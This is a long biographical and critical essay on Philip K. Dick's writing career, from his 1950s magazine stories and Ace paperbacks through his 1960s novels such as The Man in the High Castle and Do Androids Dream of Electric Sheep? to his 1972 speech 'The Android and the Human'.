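# Philip K. Dick's science fiction career, from the Berkeley pulp stories to Blade Runner

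## How did Dick become a science fiction writer in Berkeley in the 1950s?

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) was an American science fiction writer who wrote about 45 novels and 120 short stories. He moved to Berkeley, California, at nine, sold his first story there in 1951, and spent nearly all his working life in the state. In the 1950s he wrote magazine stories and cheap paperback novels. In the 1960s he wrote most of the books that readers now know him for, including *The Man in the High Castle* and *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* In the 1970s he wrote speeches, essays and an enormous private journal, which he began after a series of visions in early 1974 and never finished. He died in March 1982, less than four months before the opening of *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's film of *Do Androids Dream*. Throughout his career he asked what is real and what makes a being human, starting with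 the stories he wrote quickly for money in his twenties.

### The magazine market

In the early 1950s, new science fiction writers had few places to sell their work besides the pulp magazines, cheap fiction magazines that paid by the word. Many had by then shrunk to digest size. A writer mailed a typescript to an editor, who bought it, asked for changes or rejected it. The writer then sent a rejected story to the next magazine on their list. Dick's list included *Planet Stories*, *If*, *Astounding*, *Galaxy* and *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* (*F&SF*).

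*Philip K. Dick*, a brief biography by Lord RC on a fan site, dates Dick's arrangement with the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, which could take over mailing his stories, to the spring of 1952. The agency represented him for the rest of his career. Its staff recorded the day each manuscript arrived and graded some of them, "G" for good and "G plus" for better. Those records show how unpredictable the wait for publication was. According to the same site's page on *Impostor*, that story reached the agency on 24 February 1953, and it was in *Astounding* by June. "Autofac" took thirteen months to get from the agency into *Galaxy*, and "Pay for the Printer" took more than two and a half years to reach print. A writer who hoped to live on word rates had to keep many stories in circulation at once.

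Editors also rewrote the stories they bought. Horace Gold of *Galaxy* routinely changed stories after accepting them, and Dick complained about what Gold had done to "Autofac" even though *Galaxy* was his main source of income. Poul Anderson, Dick's friend and fellow Berkeley writer, said that everyone grumbled and that anyone but Robert Heinlein was at the bottom of the heap, but that a writer who lost out on one story knew "there was always more where that had come from." Gillespie (1990) quotes him in *The Non-Science Fiction Novels Of Philip K. Dick (1928–82)*, a talk to an Australian science fiction group.

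### Boucher's workshop and "Roog"

Dick's regular job from 1948 to 1952 was at Art Music, a record store on Telegraph Avenue. He enrolled at Berkeley in September 1949 and left on 11 November, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Dick, Philip K* says he spent one year there. He took classes in history, psychology, philosophy and zoology, and seems to have left because of anxiety. He also disliked the compulsory officer training.

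Dick had read science fiction since he was twelve, but he had also been reading the nineteenth-century European novelists, and Gillespie writes that early on he wanted to be an American Balzac or Maupassant. Anthony Boucher turned him towards the magazines. Boucher was a writer and critic who had founded *F&SF* with J. Francis McComas in 1949, and he ran a writing class in his Berkeley living room. Dick attended few of the sessions, but he later said he valued hearing Boucher read the students' stories aloud and then explain how to fix them.

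One of these stories, *Roog*, was about a dog. Lord RC's page on it reprints the letters that Dick sent to the magazine in the autumn of 1951. On 29 October he told McComas that he had cut the story from 19 pages to 9 and was ready to revise it again if that was not enough. Ten days later he thanked both editors for his first acceptance and called the fee "a lot of money for one story," without naming the sum. In 1976 he remembered a bigger cut, from eight or nine thousand words to about two thousand, but the 1951 letter is the better evidence. Nineteen typed pages would not ordinarily hold eight thousand words, so either there was a still longer draft or his account of the cutting had grown with retelling.

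Dick based "Roog" on a real dog called Snooper, who used to wake him at five every Friday morning by barking at the garbagemen. Dick began to wonder how the world looked to an animal that watched its owners store good food in a metal bin all week and then let strangers take it away. He tells the story from the point of view of a dog named Boris, so the reader sees the garbagemen as Boris does. They are Roogs, creatures with thin necks and wobbling heads, who accept the garbage as an offering in place of the people in the house. One day it will no longer satisfy them. Boris seems to be right, since nothing in the story contradicts him, but he can only bark, and the people he is trying to save think he is a nuisance.

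The anthologist Judith Merril rejected the story because, she said, garbagemen do not look like that and do not eat people. Dick replied that to the dog, they do. He recalled that his agent also sent him very long letters insisting that the inner world of dreams and the outer world of objects never mix, and that he eventually gave up fantasy and wrote science fiction instead. This account simplifies what happened, since he was selling science fiction from the start, but it fits what he told the *F&SF* editors in 1951, that most of his writing tended towards "fantasy of a religious, drifting nature."

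His neighbours were no more encouraging. Dick later said that everyone in Berkeley was a writer and nobody had sold anything. He recalled that they considered it a little crass to submit a story to a magazine, and worse to submit science fiction. People asked about his serious writing, although he had thought "Roog" was serious.

Dick's rejections continued for some time after his first sale, but he began to sell other stories too. His wife Kleo remembered having fifteen or twenty stories in the mail before one sold, and a morning when seventeen manuscripts came back together and lay all over the front porch. The two of them addressed new envelopes and sent them all out again. By 5 March 1952 he had sold five stories, three of them to *F&SF*. Lord RC puts the total at 15 by the time he joined the agency that spring, but ten more sales in a few weeks would be remarkable. *F&SF* did not publish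 "Roog" until February 1953, so his first appearance in a professional magazine was "Beyond Lies the Wub", in the July 1952 issue of *Planet Stories*.

After that Dick wrote stories quickly. Gillespie counts 63 written and sold by the end of 1954, or about five every three months, and Lord RC counts 82 written and published between 1952 and 1958. In one month of 1953, seven of his stories were on sale at the same time. The editors of *F&SF* introduced him that year as "one of the most prolific new professionals in the field."

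### Three stories about machines

Dick wrote many of the 82 stories quickly and ended them with a twist. In the best ones, the twist changes the reader's idea of what a person is.

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) begins six years into a nuclear war that has reduced Europe and most of North America to ash. The Americans have moved their government to the Moon and were close to losing until their underground factories began making "claws", small bladed spheres that hunt by body warmth. The factories run without people, and the claws repair and redesign themselves. American troops wear wrist tabs that protect them by giving off radiation. Major Hendricks crosses the waste to answer a Russian request for talks, and on the way he picks up a silent boy called David, who carries a teddy bear. Russian soldiers blow the boy apart, and the wheels and relays that roll out show that he was a machine.

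The three survivors at the Russian post, Klaus, Rudi and a young woman named Tasso, explain that the factories have begun making copies of human beings to get inside bunkers, and that the tabs do not stop them. Metal plates from the wreckage identify a First Variety, a wounded soldier who begs to be let in, and a Third, the David. Nobody has seen a Second. Klaus decides that Rudi is the Second Variety and shoots him, but Rudi turns out to be human. Later Tasso shoots Klaus, who bursts apart into gears. Hendricks, badly hurt, trusts her with the only escape ship and the signal that will bring it down safely at the Moon Base. Then he looks at the plate inside Klaus's skull and finds that Klaus was a Fourth Variety. When a line of identical Tassos comes over the hill, it is clear that she was the Second.

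In "Second Variety," Dick gives the reader fair clues about who is a machine, and they are more disturbing on a second reading. David refuses bread and mutton, which ought to give him away, but Hendricks supposes that he is a mutant with a special diet. Tasso, also a machine, smokes and drinks coffee, so the same test does not expose her. Klaus, another machine, remarks that "soldiers are suckers for children," while Rudi, a man, insists that the things only look like people. Soldiers open the bunker door out of pity. As the Tassos reach Hendricks, his last thought is that each carries a bomb meant for the other varieties, and he is faintly cheered that the machines are already arming against one another.

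"Impostor", which appeared a month later, turns the doubt on the hero's own identity. Spence Olham is working on a weapon against alien invaders when Major Peters, a security officer, arrests him. Peters believes he is a robot that the aliens sent to replace Olham, carrying a bomb that a certain phrase will set off. Olham remembers his wife and his job and is sure he is himself. He escapes from the Moon, where his captors had meant to destroy him, returns to Earth, and leads his pursuers to the wrecked alien ship, where he expects to find the robot's body. They find the real Olham's corpse and a bloody knife. When he starts to say that he must be the robot, his words set off the bomb.

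The story works because Dick tells it almost entirely from Olham's point of view, so the reader has the same evidence as Olham and makes the same mistake. Olham can't use his memory to tell whether he is human, because the robot's makers copied that too. Dick later called this his first story on the question of whether a man is human or merely programmed to believe he is, and admitted that he had since "done it to death."

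In "Autofac" (*Galaxy*, November 1955), a network of automatic factories set up to supply the population through a global war keeps running after the war ends. The factories still deliver food and goods to the survivors, but they are using up the resources that people would need to make things for themselves, and nobody knows how to tell them to stop. Three men wreck a delivery, and the truck radios for an identical replacement. The men then pretend to be disgusted by the milk and receive a complaints form, on which they write that the product is "thoroughly pizzled", a word chosen because it means nothing. In response, a machine arrives that can discuss defects in the milk but cannot understand the general idea that the factories should shut down.

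So the men set neighbouring factories competing for scarce materials, and the factories go to war. Afterwards the men explore a ruined plant and find a hidden level still working, firing off metal seeds that will each grow into a small factory. The complaints form is comic and the seeds are horrifying because the network is doing exactly what its designers built it to do, and they left no way for anyone to tell it to stop.

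### Ace Books and the move to novels

In 1954 Dick met A. E. van Vogt, an established writer whose work he admired, at a science fiction convention. According to the Encyclopedia.com biography *Dick, Philip K*, van Vogt told him that novels paid better than stories, even at science fiction rates. Dick took the advice and wrote only two short stories between 1956 and 1962.

Dick's main buyer was Ace Books, which specialised in the Ace Double, a paperback that bound two short novels back to back. *Solar Lottery* came out in 1955 in an Ace Double with Leigh Brackett's *The Big Jump*. In its future world, a random draw decides who rules, and assassins may legally try to kill the winner. Telepaths guard the winner, so the plotters send an artificial man steered by a series of operators in random order, which leaves no steady intention for a telepath to read. The plot clearly resembles van Vogt's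 work, as *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* notes.

Ace published *The World Jones Made* and *The Man Who Japed* in 1956. Three more of his Ace books, *The Cosmic Puppets*, *Dr. Futurity* and *Vulcan's Hammer*, were magazine stories that Dick had lengthened and sold again. Gillespie says that none of his science fiction novels in this period brought an advance of more than $2,000. In January 1960, after five years of selling to the Ace editor Donald Wollheim, Dick told his agent that he still could not tell what Wollheim would like.

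*Eye in the Sky* (1957) is the best of Dick's 1950s Ace novels. An accident at a particle accelerator knocks eight people unconscious, and they find themselves together in a world that runs on the beliefs of one of them, an old soldier with a harsh and literal religion. Prayers and curses work there. When they escape, they fall into the worlds of others in the group, including a prudish woman who abolishes whatever offends her and a paranoid woman whose fears make even the house hostile. Boris the dog only saw the world in his own way, but in this novel everyone has to live in the world as one character sees it.

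*Time Out of Joint*, which Dick wrote in 1958, is set in a false world that was deliberately built. Ragle Gumm lives in a quiet American suburb of the 1950s and makes his living by winning the same newspaper contest every day, guessing where a little green man will appear next. As the illusion begins to fail, a soft-drink stand dissolves in front of him and leaves a slip of paper with the words "soft-drink stand" on it. The year is really 1998, Earth is at war with its colonists on the Moon, and Gumm's guesses predict where their missiles will fall. The strain of the work had broken him, so the authorities built a town where he could continue it as a game. Lippincott, a general publisher, released the novel in hardcover in 1959. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it a bridge to the later books, with the difference that Gumm can still escape the false world and find a real one outside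 it.

### The mainstream novels

The suburb in *Time Out of Joint* is convincing partly because Dick had practised by writing realistic novels about shopkeepers, salesmen and unhappy couples in California. He wrote these throughout the decade and cared about them more than his science fiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Critical disjuncture*, an article on his admission to the Library of America, calls mainstream acceptance his first ambition as a novelist. Nine of the mainstream novels survive, and three are lost.

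*Mary and the Giant*, written between 1953 and 1955, is one example. Mary Anne Reynolds, young and restless in a small Californian town, hangs around a jazz bar and gets involved with a black singer, then with the middle-aged owner of a new record shop. Gillespie thinks it the best of the group. The characters drive the plot, and nobody's reality dissolves. Dick had worked in a record shop himself.

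The agency tried to sell these books without much liking them. Its reader wrote of *A Time for George Stavros*, "Didn't like this before, & still don't," according to the fan site's history of the novel. The summary of another lost novel, *Pilgrim on the Hill*, ended by asking in capitals what it all meant. Four publishers rejected *Nicholas and the Higs* at 128,000 words, and nine more rejected it after Dick cut it to 75,000. He came closest to a sale with Harcourt Brace, which had rejected everything he had sent but saw enough promise to give him a contract and a $500 advance for a new novel. He reworked *George Stavros* as *Humpty Dumpty in Oakland* and delivered it in October 1960, but Harcourt Brace rejected it too.

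Critics disagree about whether the publishers were wrong. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who read the manuscripts for a study of Dick, found them long-winded, humourless and dull, with odd bits of fantasy that never fit the realism. Gillespie set out to refute him and partly succeeded. He makes a good case that the books are funny, and he suspects that their frankness about sex and race frightened publishers in the 1950s. That is plausible, but he cites no publisher's letter as evidence. He also concedes that the books are nowhere near as interesting as Dick's best science fiction. In its notes, the agency complained that they were rambling and murky, which is close to Robinson's view.

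*Confessions of a Crap Artist*, written in 1959, is the exception to most of this. Jack Isidore, a collector of worthless facts and crank theories, moves in with his sister Fay and her husband in rural Marin County and solemnly records the breakdown of their marriage. Dick uses several narrators, so the reader again depends on whoever is narrating, but this time the crank is sometimes the most reliable of them. It was the only one of Dick's mainstream novels published in his lifetime, and it did not appear until 1975, when Paul Williams published it at a small press, Entwhistle Books.

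In 1960 Dick wrote that he was prepared to "take twenty to thirty years to succeed as a literary writer." About three years later, in January 1963, the agency returned all his unsold mainstream novels in one large package left on his doorstep, according to his biographer Lawrence Sutin, whom Gillespie quotes. (Another record dates the return to 24 July.) By then he had a third wife and a small daughter to support, and science fiction was the only work he could sell. *The Man in the High Castle*, published the previous autumn, would go on to win a Hugo Award, the annual prize voted by members of the World Science Fiction Convention.

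## What did he write in the 1960s, and why did The Man in the High Castle matter?

Dick wrote *The Man in the High Castle* in 1961, when by his own account he had given up writing. He told DePerez (1976), in *An Interview with Philip K. Dick*, that he was helping his wife with her jewellery business and disliked the jobs she gave him. He pretended to be writing a very important book, and had to start typing to keep up the pretence. He said he began with no notes, only an idea he had wanted to use for years, that Germany and Japan had beaten the United States.

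The same year, he gave a different account in a radio interview, *Hour 25* (Hodel, 1976). He claimed to have done seven years of research, some of it in Gestapo papers that he had to read in the stacks of the Berkeley library. The two accounts are compatible if the notes he lacked were for the plot. The novel's acknowledgements list several histories of Nazi Germany and the diaries of Joseph Goebbels, so he had done some of the reading.

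### A world in which the Axis won

In the novel's history, an assassin kills Franklin Roosevelt in 1933. The Depression drags on, the United States stays out of the war for too long, and the Allies surrender in 1947. By 1962 Japan controls the Pacific coast and Germany controls the East, with a neutral strip in the Rocky Mountains between them. The rulers rarely appear in the book. Frank Frink is a metalworker in San Francisco who hides that he is Jewish. His former wife Juliana teaches judo in Colorado. Robert Childan sells American antiques to Japanese collectors, and one of his customers is Nobusuke Tagomi, a trade official. When the Germans try to extradite Frink, Tagomi, who has never met him, saves his life by refusing to sign the order.

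Several characters read *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, a novel by Hawthorne Abendsen in which the Allies won. The Germans have banned it. Abendsen's history also differs from ours: Roosevelt steps down after two terms, the next president moves the fleet out of Pearl Harbor before the Japanese can attack it, and Britain later wins a cold war against the United States. Juliana discovers that her new lover is a Nazi agent on his way to murder Abendsen. She kills him and goes to warn the author, who turns out to live in an ordinary house.

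Abendsen admits that he wrote his book with the help of the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. The user asks a question, tosses coins to form a figure of six lines called a hexagram, and reads its text. Juliana asks the oracle why it wrote the book. She gets the hexagram called Inner Truth and takes it to mean that Germany and Japan really lost the war. The story ends soon afterward, and nobody can say what follows from this.

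Dick had found the *I Ching* around 1960 through Carl Jung, who wrote an introduction to the English translation, and he used it the way Abendsen does. He told Cover (1974), in *Vertex Interviews Philip K. Dick*, that whenever a character consulted the oracle, he tossed the coins himself and wrote down the result. If the coins had advised Juliana against warning Abendsen, he would have kept her away. In 1974 he still recommended the book as a guide to conduct. Two years later he called it "a malicious spirit" and complained to DePerez that it had abandoned him at the end of the novel and so left the ending unresolved. The ending is better that way, because settling which world was real would have made Juliana's discovery an ordinary plot twist.

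Dick raises the same doubts about objects as about history. Frink's old employer makes fake antiques, and Childan has been selling them without knowing it. The factory owner shows a woman two cigarette lighters and tells her that one was in Roosevelt's pocket when he died. She can't tell which, and neither could anyone else without the certificate. The lighter's value depends on a story about it, which a forger can supply. Frink then starts making modern jewellery that has no history, and a Japanese customer finds a spiritual quality in it that the antiques lack. Tagomi, horrified after shooting two German agents with an antique pistol, stares at one of Frink's silver pins and for a few minutes finds himself in the reader's own San Francisco, with an ugly freeway on the waterfront and white people who do not defer to him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats forgery as central to Dick's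 work from this novel on, since so many of his later worlds are fakes made by a god or something posing as one.

The critic Darko Suvin (1975), in *Philip K. Dick's Opus*, identifies a new construction in which Dick tells each part of the story in the third person, limited to what one character sees and thinks. One or two people dominate most of his earlier novels, but here he gives equal attention to an official, a shopkeeper, a craftsman and a judo teacher, so the reader sees the occupation from several levels of power. Suvin also considers the book's assumption that a victorious Japan would have been far gentler than Germany a major political blunder. The objection is fair, because Tagomi is the most decent man in the story and Dick shows little of what Japanese rule meant for the rest of Asia.

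Dick told Lupoff (1987), in *A Conversation With Philip K. Dick*, that nobody could explain *The Man in the High Castle* from his Ace books alone, and that *Confessions of a Crap Artist* was the link between them. The small businessman, the craftsman and the broken marriage in *High Castle* come from the kind of realistic novel he had been failing to sell.

### What the Hugo changed

Putnam published *The Man in the High Castle* in hardcover in October 1962, and it won the Hugo for best novel at the 1963 convention in Washington. The roughly 600 people who attended, and the many others who followed the award, now saw Dick as a leading writer in the field rather than just a dependable supplier of paperbacks.

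Dick's agency sent back his unsold mainstream novels in the year he won the Hugo, before the vote, which suggests that the award confirmed a choice publishers had already made for him. Lord RC gives the award more weight, writing that it settled Dick's career as a science fiction writer and ended his hopes of mainstream recognition.

It did little for his income. The figures Dick gave from memory in the 1970s are small even for the books that did well. *Time Out of Joint*, his first hardcover, had brought him $750, and his agent was excited enough to send a telegram about it. *Solar Lottery* earned him about $1,500 over some twenty years, though it was in print for much of that time. The paperback rights to *Ubik*, one of his best-known novels of the decade, sold for $10,000, but Doubleday kept half. He told Hodel that he "really took it bad" when he learned that a newly hired grocery clerk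 made more money than he did.

Literary critics outside the field also took little notice. The novelist Jonathan Lethem edited Dick's novels for the Library of America. In an interview with Kelley (2007), *Jonathan Lethem on Philip K. Dick*, he says Dick sometimes thought he had lost his chance as a literary writer and at other times thought he had done great things in a despised form without anyone noticing.

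### Twenty novels in seven years

Lord RC counts twenty novels that Dick wrote between 1962 and 1969, an average of about three a year. By the Encyclopedia's dates, Dick wrote nine of them in 1963 and 1964 alone.

Money explains much of this. A writer who gets a small advance and almost nothing afterwards has to sell another book, and Dick's agent sold sixteen books to Ace over the years. Dick said that he used to type from noon until two in the morning, and that a beginner had to do this to survive on $2,000 a year.

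He also took a lot of amphetamines, which he said went with writing all day and all night. But he told DePerez that a hospital had found the drugs never reached his brain and had worked only as a placebo. It is hard to see how the blood tests he mentioned could have shown that. Still, he had just written a 70,000-word draft in twelve days without amphetamines, so they can be at most a partial explanation, which is what Lethem calls them.

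Publishers did not release the books in the order in which he wrote them. Some came out within months, while others waited for years:

| Novel | Written | Published as a book |
|---|---|---|
| *The Man in the High Castle* | 1961 | 1962 |
| *We Can Build You* | 1962 | 1972 |
| *Martian Time-Slip* | 1962 | 1964 |
| *Dr. Bloodmoney* | 1963 | 1965 |
| *Now Wait for Last Year* | 1963 | 1966 |
| *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* | 1964 | 1964 or 1965 (sources differ) |
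| *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* | 1966 | 1968 |
| *Ubik* | 1966 | 1969 |
| *A Maze of Death* | 1968 | 1970 |
| *Our Friends from Frolix 8* | 1968–69 | 1970 |

*Martian Time-Slip* takes place in a dry, shabby colony where Arnie Kott, a union boss, controls much of the water. Kott hopes to profit from Manfred, an autistic boy who can see the future, and hires Jack Bohlen, a repairman with a history of schizophrenia, to build a machine for talking to the boy. Manfred foresees decay. He looks at a planned housing block and sees the ruin it will become, with himself trapped inside as an old man. Dick narrates one evening at Kott's home several times, each version more distorted than the last, until the reader can't be sure whose perceptions these are. In Middletown Public Library's *PKD Panel* (2019), the critic Andrew M. Butler recalls that Dick agreed with one interviewer that the novel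 was his best book and horribly neglected, and with another that it was overrated.

In *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch*, colonists on Mars escape their misery with a drug that lets them live temporarily inside a set of dolls. The industrialist Palmer Eldritch returns from deep space with a stronger drug and the slogan "God promises eternal life. We can deliver it." Those who take it enter worlds that Eldritch controls. Even after the drug seems to wear off, they see his artificial eyes, metal hand and steel teeth on other people, and then on themselves. Dick said he wrote the book before he had seen LSD, and that he invented the flashbacks because the worst thing he could imagine was returning to reality and finding the nightmare still there. He also told Lupoff that he was going back to letting the contents of a mind loose in the outer world, which his agent had once called impossible.

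*Ubik* begins with a bomb on the Moon that seems to kill Glen Runciter, whose company hires out people able to block telepaths. His employees hurry him back to Earth, hoping to preserve him in "half-life", a fading state in which the dead can still talk to the living. Then cigarettes go stale, modern machines turn into older ones, and Runciter's face appears on the employees' coins. Joe Chip, a technician who is always short of money, learns that he and his colleagues probably died in the explosion and that Runciter is alive and trying to reach them. Another half-lifer, a boy named Jory, is feeding on them, and only a spray called Ubik holds off the decay. On the last page Runciter, supposedly safe among the living, finds Joe Chip's face on his coins.

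### Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?

Dick wrote this novel in the same year as *Ubik*. After a nuclear war, radioactive dust covers a half-empty San Francisco, and the government offers a free android to anyone who will emigrate to another planet. Sims points out in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology* that manufacturers first built androids as soldiers and then adapted them as servants. People whom the dust has damaged become "specials", and society no longer treats them as part of mankind. Androids have bodies of living tissue and look human. Some kill their owners and flee to Earth, where bounty hunters kill them, which is officially called "retiring" them. Rick Deckard, who works for the San Francisco police, has to retire six of the newest model, the Nexus-6.

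The dust has also killed most of the animals. Caring for one is a moral duty and a mark of status, and people who can't afford a real animal buy an electric copy. Deckard's sheep died of tetanus, so he keeps an electric one on his roof and hides this from most of his neighbours. He wants a live animal, the accepted proof of compassion, and has to earn the bounty money for it by killing androids that don't want to die.

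Mercerism, the religion of those who have stayed on Earth, rests on shared feeling. A believer grips the handles of an "empathy box" and joins with everyone else using one at that moment. Together they become Wilbur Mercer, an old man climbing a barren hill while unseen enemies throw stones at him. The stones leave real wounds on the believers. Androids cannot join in, which seems to confirm that empathy separates them from humans. The police use a test based on the same idea to identify androids.

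Deckard demonstrates the Voigt-Kampff test on Rachael Rosen at the headquarters of the company that makes the Nexus-6. He sticks a wired disc to her cheek to measure how the small blood vessels widen at the start of a blush, and shines a thin beam of light into one eye to record tiny muscle changes. Then he reads out short scenes and watches two dials. In these scenes, someone gives her a calfskin wallet, a small boy shows her his butterfly collection and killing jar, and a magazine has a picture of a naked woman lying on a bearskin rug.

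Rachael says she would go to the police about the person who gave her the wallet, but her answer matters very little, since anyone can learn the approved reply. Deckard is looking for an involuntary reaction to the dead animal and how quickly it comes. When he describes a naked woman on a bearskin rug, Rachael responds to the woman and misses the bear. A subject fails by reacting too weakly or too late over a series of questions, and Deckard concludes that she is an android.

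Her employers reply that she is a human being who grew up on a spaceship and knows little about animals. If that were true, the test would have condemned a woman for her upbringing. Deckard almost accepts this, but as he packs up, he remarks that his briefcase is made of human babies' skin. The needles jump a fraction of a second late, and the company admits that she is a Nexus-6. Her employers lied about her, but a human with that upbringing could still fail the test. Most of the book's first readers owned leather goods and ate meat, and would have done badly on many of the questions.

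Deckard's superior has already warned him about another weakness in the test. Psychiatrists in Leningrad believe that a small group of human patients whose illness has flattened their emotions would fail it. A bounty hunter who met one outside a hospital would kill a human and discover the mistake afterwards. Healthy people can also lack feeling. Deckard and his wife Iran choose their moods by dialling numbers on a machine. Iran notices that she can hear the emptiness of their building without feeling anything about it. She recalls that doctors used to treat this as a symptom of mental illness, and she schedules six hours of despair twice a month.

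During the hunt, Luba Luft, an android who sings opera, tells Deckard that if indifference to androids' deaths is the sign of an android, he must be one himself. Another bounty hunter, Phil Resch, later kills her as she stands defenceless in a lift. Deckard is so shocked by his coldness that he expects Resch to be an android. He even hopes so, because that would explain the killing. But Resch, who loves his pet squirrel, takes the test and proves to be human.

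The test asks about animals, so a man who is tender to a squirrel and enjoys killing androids can pass it easily. Deckard says Resch has a defect in his feelings towards androids, which nobody tests for. He then wires himself up and has Resch watch the dials while he describes killing a female android, and the needles rise. Resch puts this down to sexual attraction and thinks Deckard will get over it. He also says the test leaves out questions about androids for a practical reason, because a bounty hunter who felt for them could not do the work.

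Deckard's sympathy nearly stops him. He sleeps with Rachael, who then tells him that she has slept with other bounty hunters to make them unable to kill androids, and that this failed only with Resch. Deckard cannot bring himself to kill her, but he then kills the last three fugitives, one of whom looks exactly like her. Barlow (1991) writes in *Victimized Victimizers* that Deckard at least learns to respect the life of an android. Sims goes further and argues that the real danger is humans who lose their empathy by enslaving androids without guilt.

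Dick makes both readings difficult. The last three fugitives hide with John Isidore, a special who has failed the official intelligence test and is kinder than anyone else in the book. He finds a live spider, and one of the fugitives cuts off four of its legs to see whether it can still walk. Rachael kills the real goat that Deckard has just bought. A television host, himself an android, reveals that Mercer is a drunken old actor on a film set. The exposure is accurate, but Mercer still appears to Isidore, admits the fraud, and gives him back the spider with its legs restored. In the desert Deckard finds a toad, a species he believed extinct, and carries it home in triumph. Iran discovers the control panel in its belly. Deckard says he would rather know, and that electric things have their lives too. Iran telephones a shop and orders artificial flies for the toad.

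### Did the novels get worse after 1966?

In his 1975 essay, Suvin divided Dick's career into an apprenticeship up to 1962, a high plateau from 1962 to 1965, and a decline from 1966. He thought Dick had stopped balancing politics with private trouble and now wrote about lonely men and insoluble puzzles. He considered *Ubik* the best of the later books but still called it "a heroic failure" because Dick breaks his own rules. For example, Dick never explains why the staff don't disconnect Jory from the other half-lifers. Suvin dismissed *Do Androids Dream* as an outright failure with an "underlying confusion between androids as wronged lower class and as inhuman menace."

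The Encyclopedia ranks *Ubik* and *A Maze of Death* as works of genius. It admires *Ubik* because it is impossible to decide what is real, which is much the same reason Suvin marks it down. Lethem thinks *Ubik* may be Dick's masterpiece, though he admits that the early chapters make little progress. Suvin is right about the plot holes, but they do less damage than he supposes, because the reader, like Joe Chip, has no reliable rules to go by. His complaint about the androids in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* is accurate, but Deckard suffers from the same confusion, and the scenes with Resch and the spider would lose their force if Dick had cleared it up.

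Suvin's dates are a bigger problem. He cites *Now Wait for Last Year*, *The Zap Gun* and *We Can Build You*, published between 1966 and 1972, as evidence of the decline, but Dick had written all three by 1964, in the middle of the supposed plateau. They show that he wrote weaker books alongside his best ones. The Encyclopedia supports this, listing ten novels from 1962 to 1965 that never quite cohere. It also treats *Martian Time-Slip*, *Dr. Bloodmoney* and *Palmer Eldritch* as his finest work, which is close to Suvin's view of the peak.

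In 2002 Suvin returned to the subject, this time using the dates when the novels were written. He called *Do Androids Dream* and *Ubik* "bridge novels" and considered *Ubik* much the richer. He held to his earlier view of the novels that followed, placing *A Maze of Death* and *Our Friends from Frolix 8* among Dick's "broken-backed narratives", though the Encyclopedia notes that some readers consider *A Maze of Death* Dick's finest book. Dick finished *Frolix 8* in 1969 and took until 1973 to complete his next novel.

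## What did his 1970s speeches and essays say separates a human from an android?

Dick published *A Maze of Death* and *Our Friends from Frolix 8* in 1970, then no newly written novel for four years. (*We Can Build You*, published in 1972, was an old manuscript.) The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates the end of his steady run of novels to this point. Other science fiction writers still admired him, and he was due to be guest of honour at a convention in Vancouver in early 1972.

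Before the trip, Dick wrote to the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, the previous year's guest, that he meant to describe what he found evil in the world, but only in order to show what he believed in. Walsh (1972) quoted the letter in *Science-fiction...comes of age*, published in a Vancouver newspaper on 18 February, and noted the "deep weariness" of Dick's recent correspondence. Dick also hoped to bring a nineteen-year-old friend who represented the kind of person he had in mind. He was planning a novel about her but had not yet written any of it.

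He gave a version of the speech at the University of British Columbia on Thursday 17 February and the convention speech that weekend. The following Monday, Walsh (1972) reported in *Canada Gains A Noted Science Fiction Writer* that Dick had arranged to sell his house near San Francisco and was going to stay in Canada, though he was back in California that spring. These reports establish the date of the speech, which some sources get wrong. The magazine *SF Commentary* printed it in December 1972, and a bookseller who later offered the 42-page typescript dated the speech to March.

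### "The Android and the Human"

Dick wrote in a letter accompanying the printed text that *The Android and the Human* (1972) tried to sum up "an entire lifetime of developing thought." He began with psychologists, who tell people to stop seeing life in stones and trees. A man who learns to see the world as dead, Dick said, may start to see his friends as stones too. Meanwhile, the machines around him are beginning to behave as if they were alive. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had compared machines with people to learn about people. Dick thought it might now be more useful to work out what machines are doing from what we know about ourselves.

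This made his old subject look out of date. For twenty years he had written about machines that pass for people, usually with a sinister purpose, as in "Second Variety". Now he said such constructs "are, in many deep ways, actually human already." In his view, they weren't trying to fool anyone and had troubles like ours, such as worn-out parts and loss of power. A little later he took much of this back, saying that machines "do not have intent in the sense that we have" and giving the example of a pistol, which people build to fire bullets but which has no desire to fire them.

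The two statements fit together only if "human" refers to how a construct behaves and not to what it wants. Dick doesn't say so, and he complicates this reading by doubting human intent as well. He borrows the philosopher Spinoza's example of a falling stone that, if it could think, would believe it wanted to fall. People may likewise mistake the effects of unconscious drives for choices. Dick imagines a man who shoots a robot and sees it bleed. The dying robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from the electric pump it had taken for the man's heart.

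Dick then turned from what a creature is made of to what other people have done to it. By "android" he now meant a person whom others have turned into a means to their own ends. He called it "the greatest evil imaginable" to restrict a free man, who makes mistakes and wanders off into foolishness, to serving an aim that isn't his, even if the aim is good and even if he never notices. He thought governments had made a science of doing this.

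Dick argued that people can be turned into androids only if they are obedient and predictable. A subject who obeys only now and then is as useless as a flashlight that lights only now and then. He also suspected that the essence of an android might be that it can't make exceptions. It keeps giving the same response after that response has stopped working.

Dick illustrated the difference with a pigeon trained to inspect parts on an assembly line. When it saw a faulty part it pecked a button, which rejected the part and released a grain of corn. The pigeon could spot smaller flaws than a human inspector could and work for eighteen hours without tiring. When the corn ran out, it kept working until somebody had to pull it off its perch. Dick said that in its place he would have cheated by rejecting a good part whenever he got hungry, whereas an android would rather starve. A human would also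 occasionally reject a part out of boredom, and no amount of testing would make him reliable again.

Dick saw the same mechanical quality in what psychiatrists called the schizoid personality, someone who thinks his way through life and feels very little. He worried that hospitals were producing it with tranquillisers and lithium, which make patients calm and predictable. This is the weakest part of the speech, because he had just explained that the drugs restore a normal chemical balance and that patients recover on them. A person who is no longer terrified may well have more choices than before.

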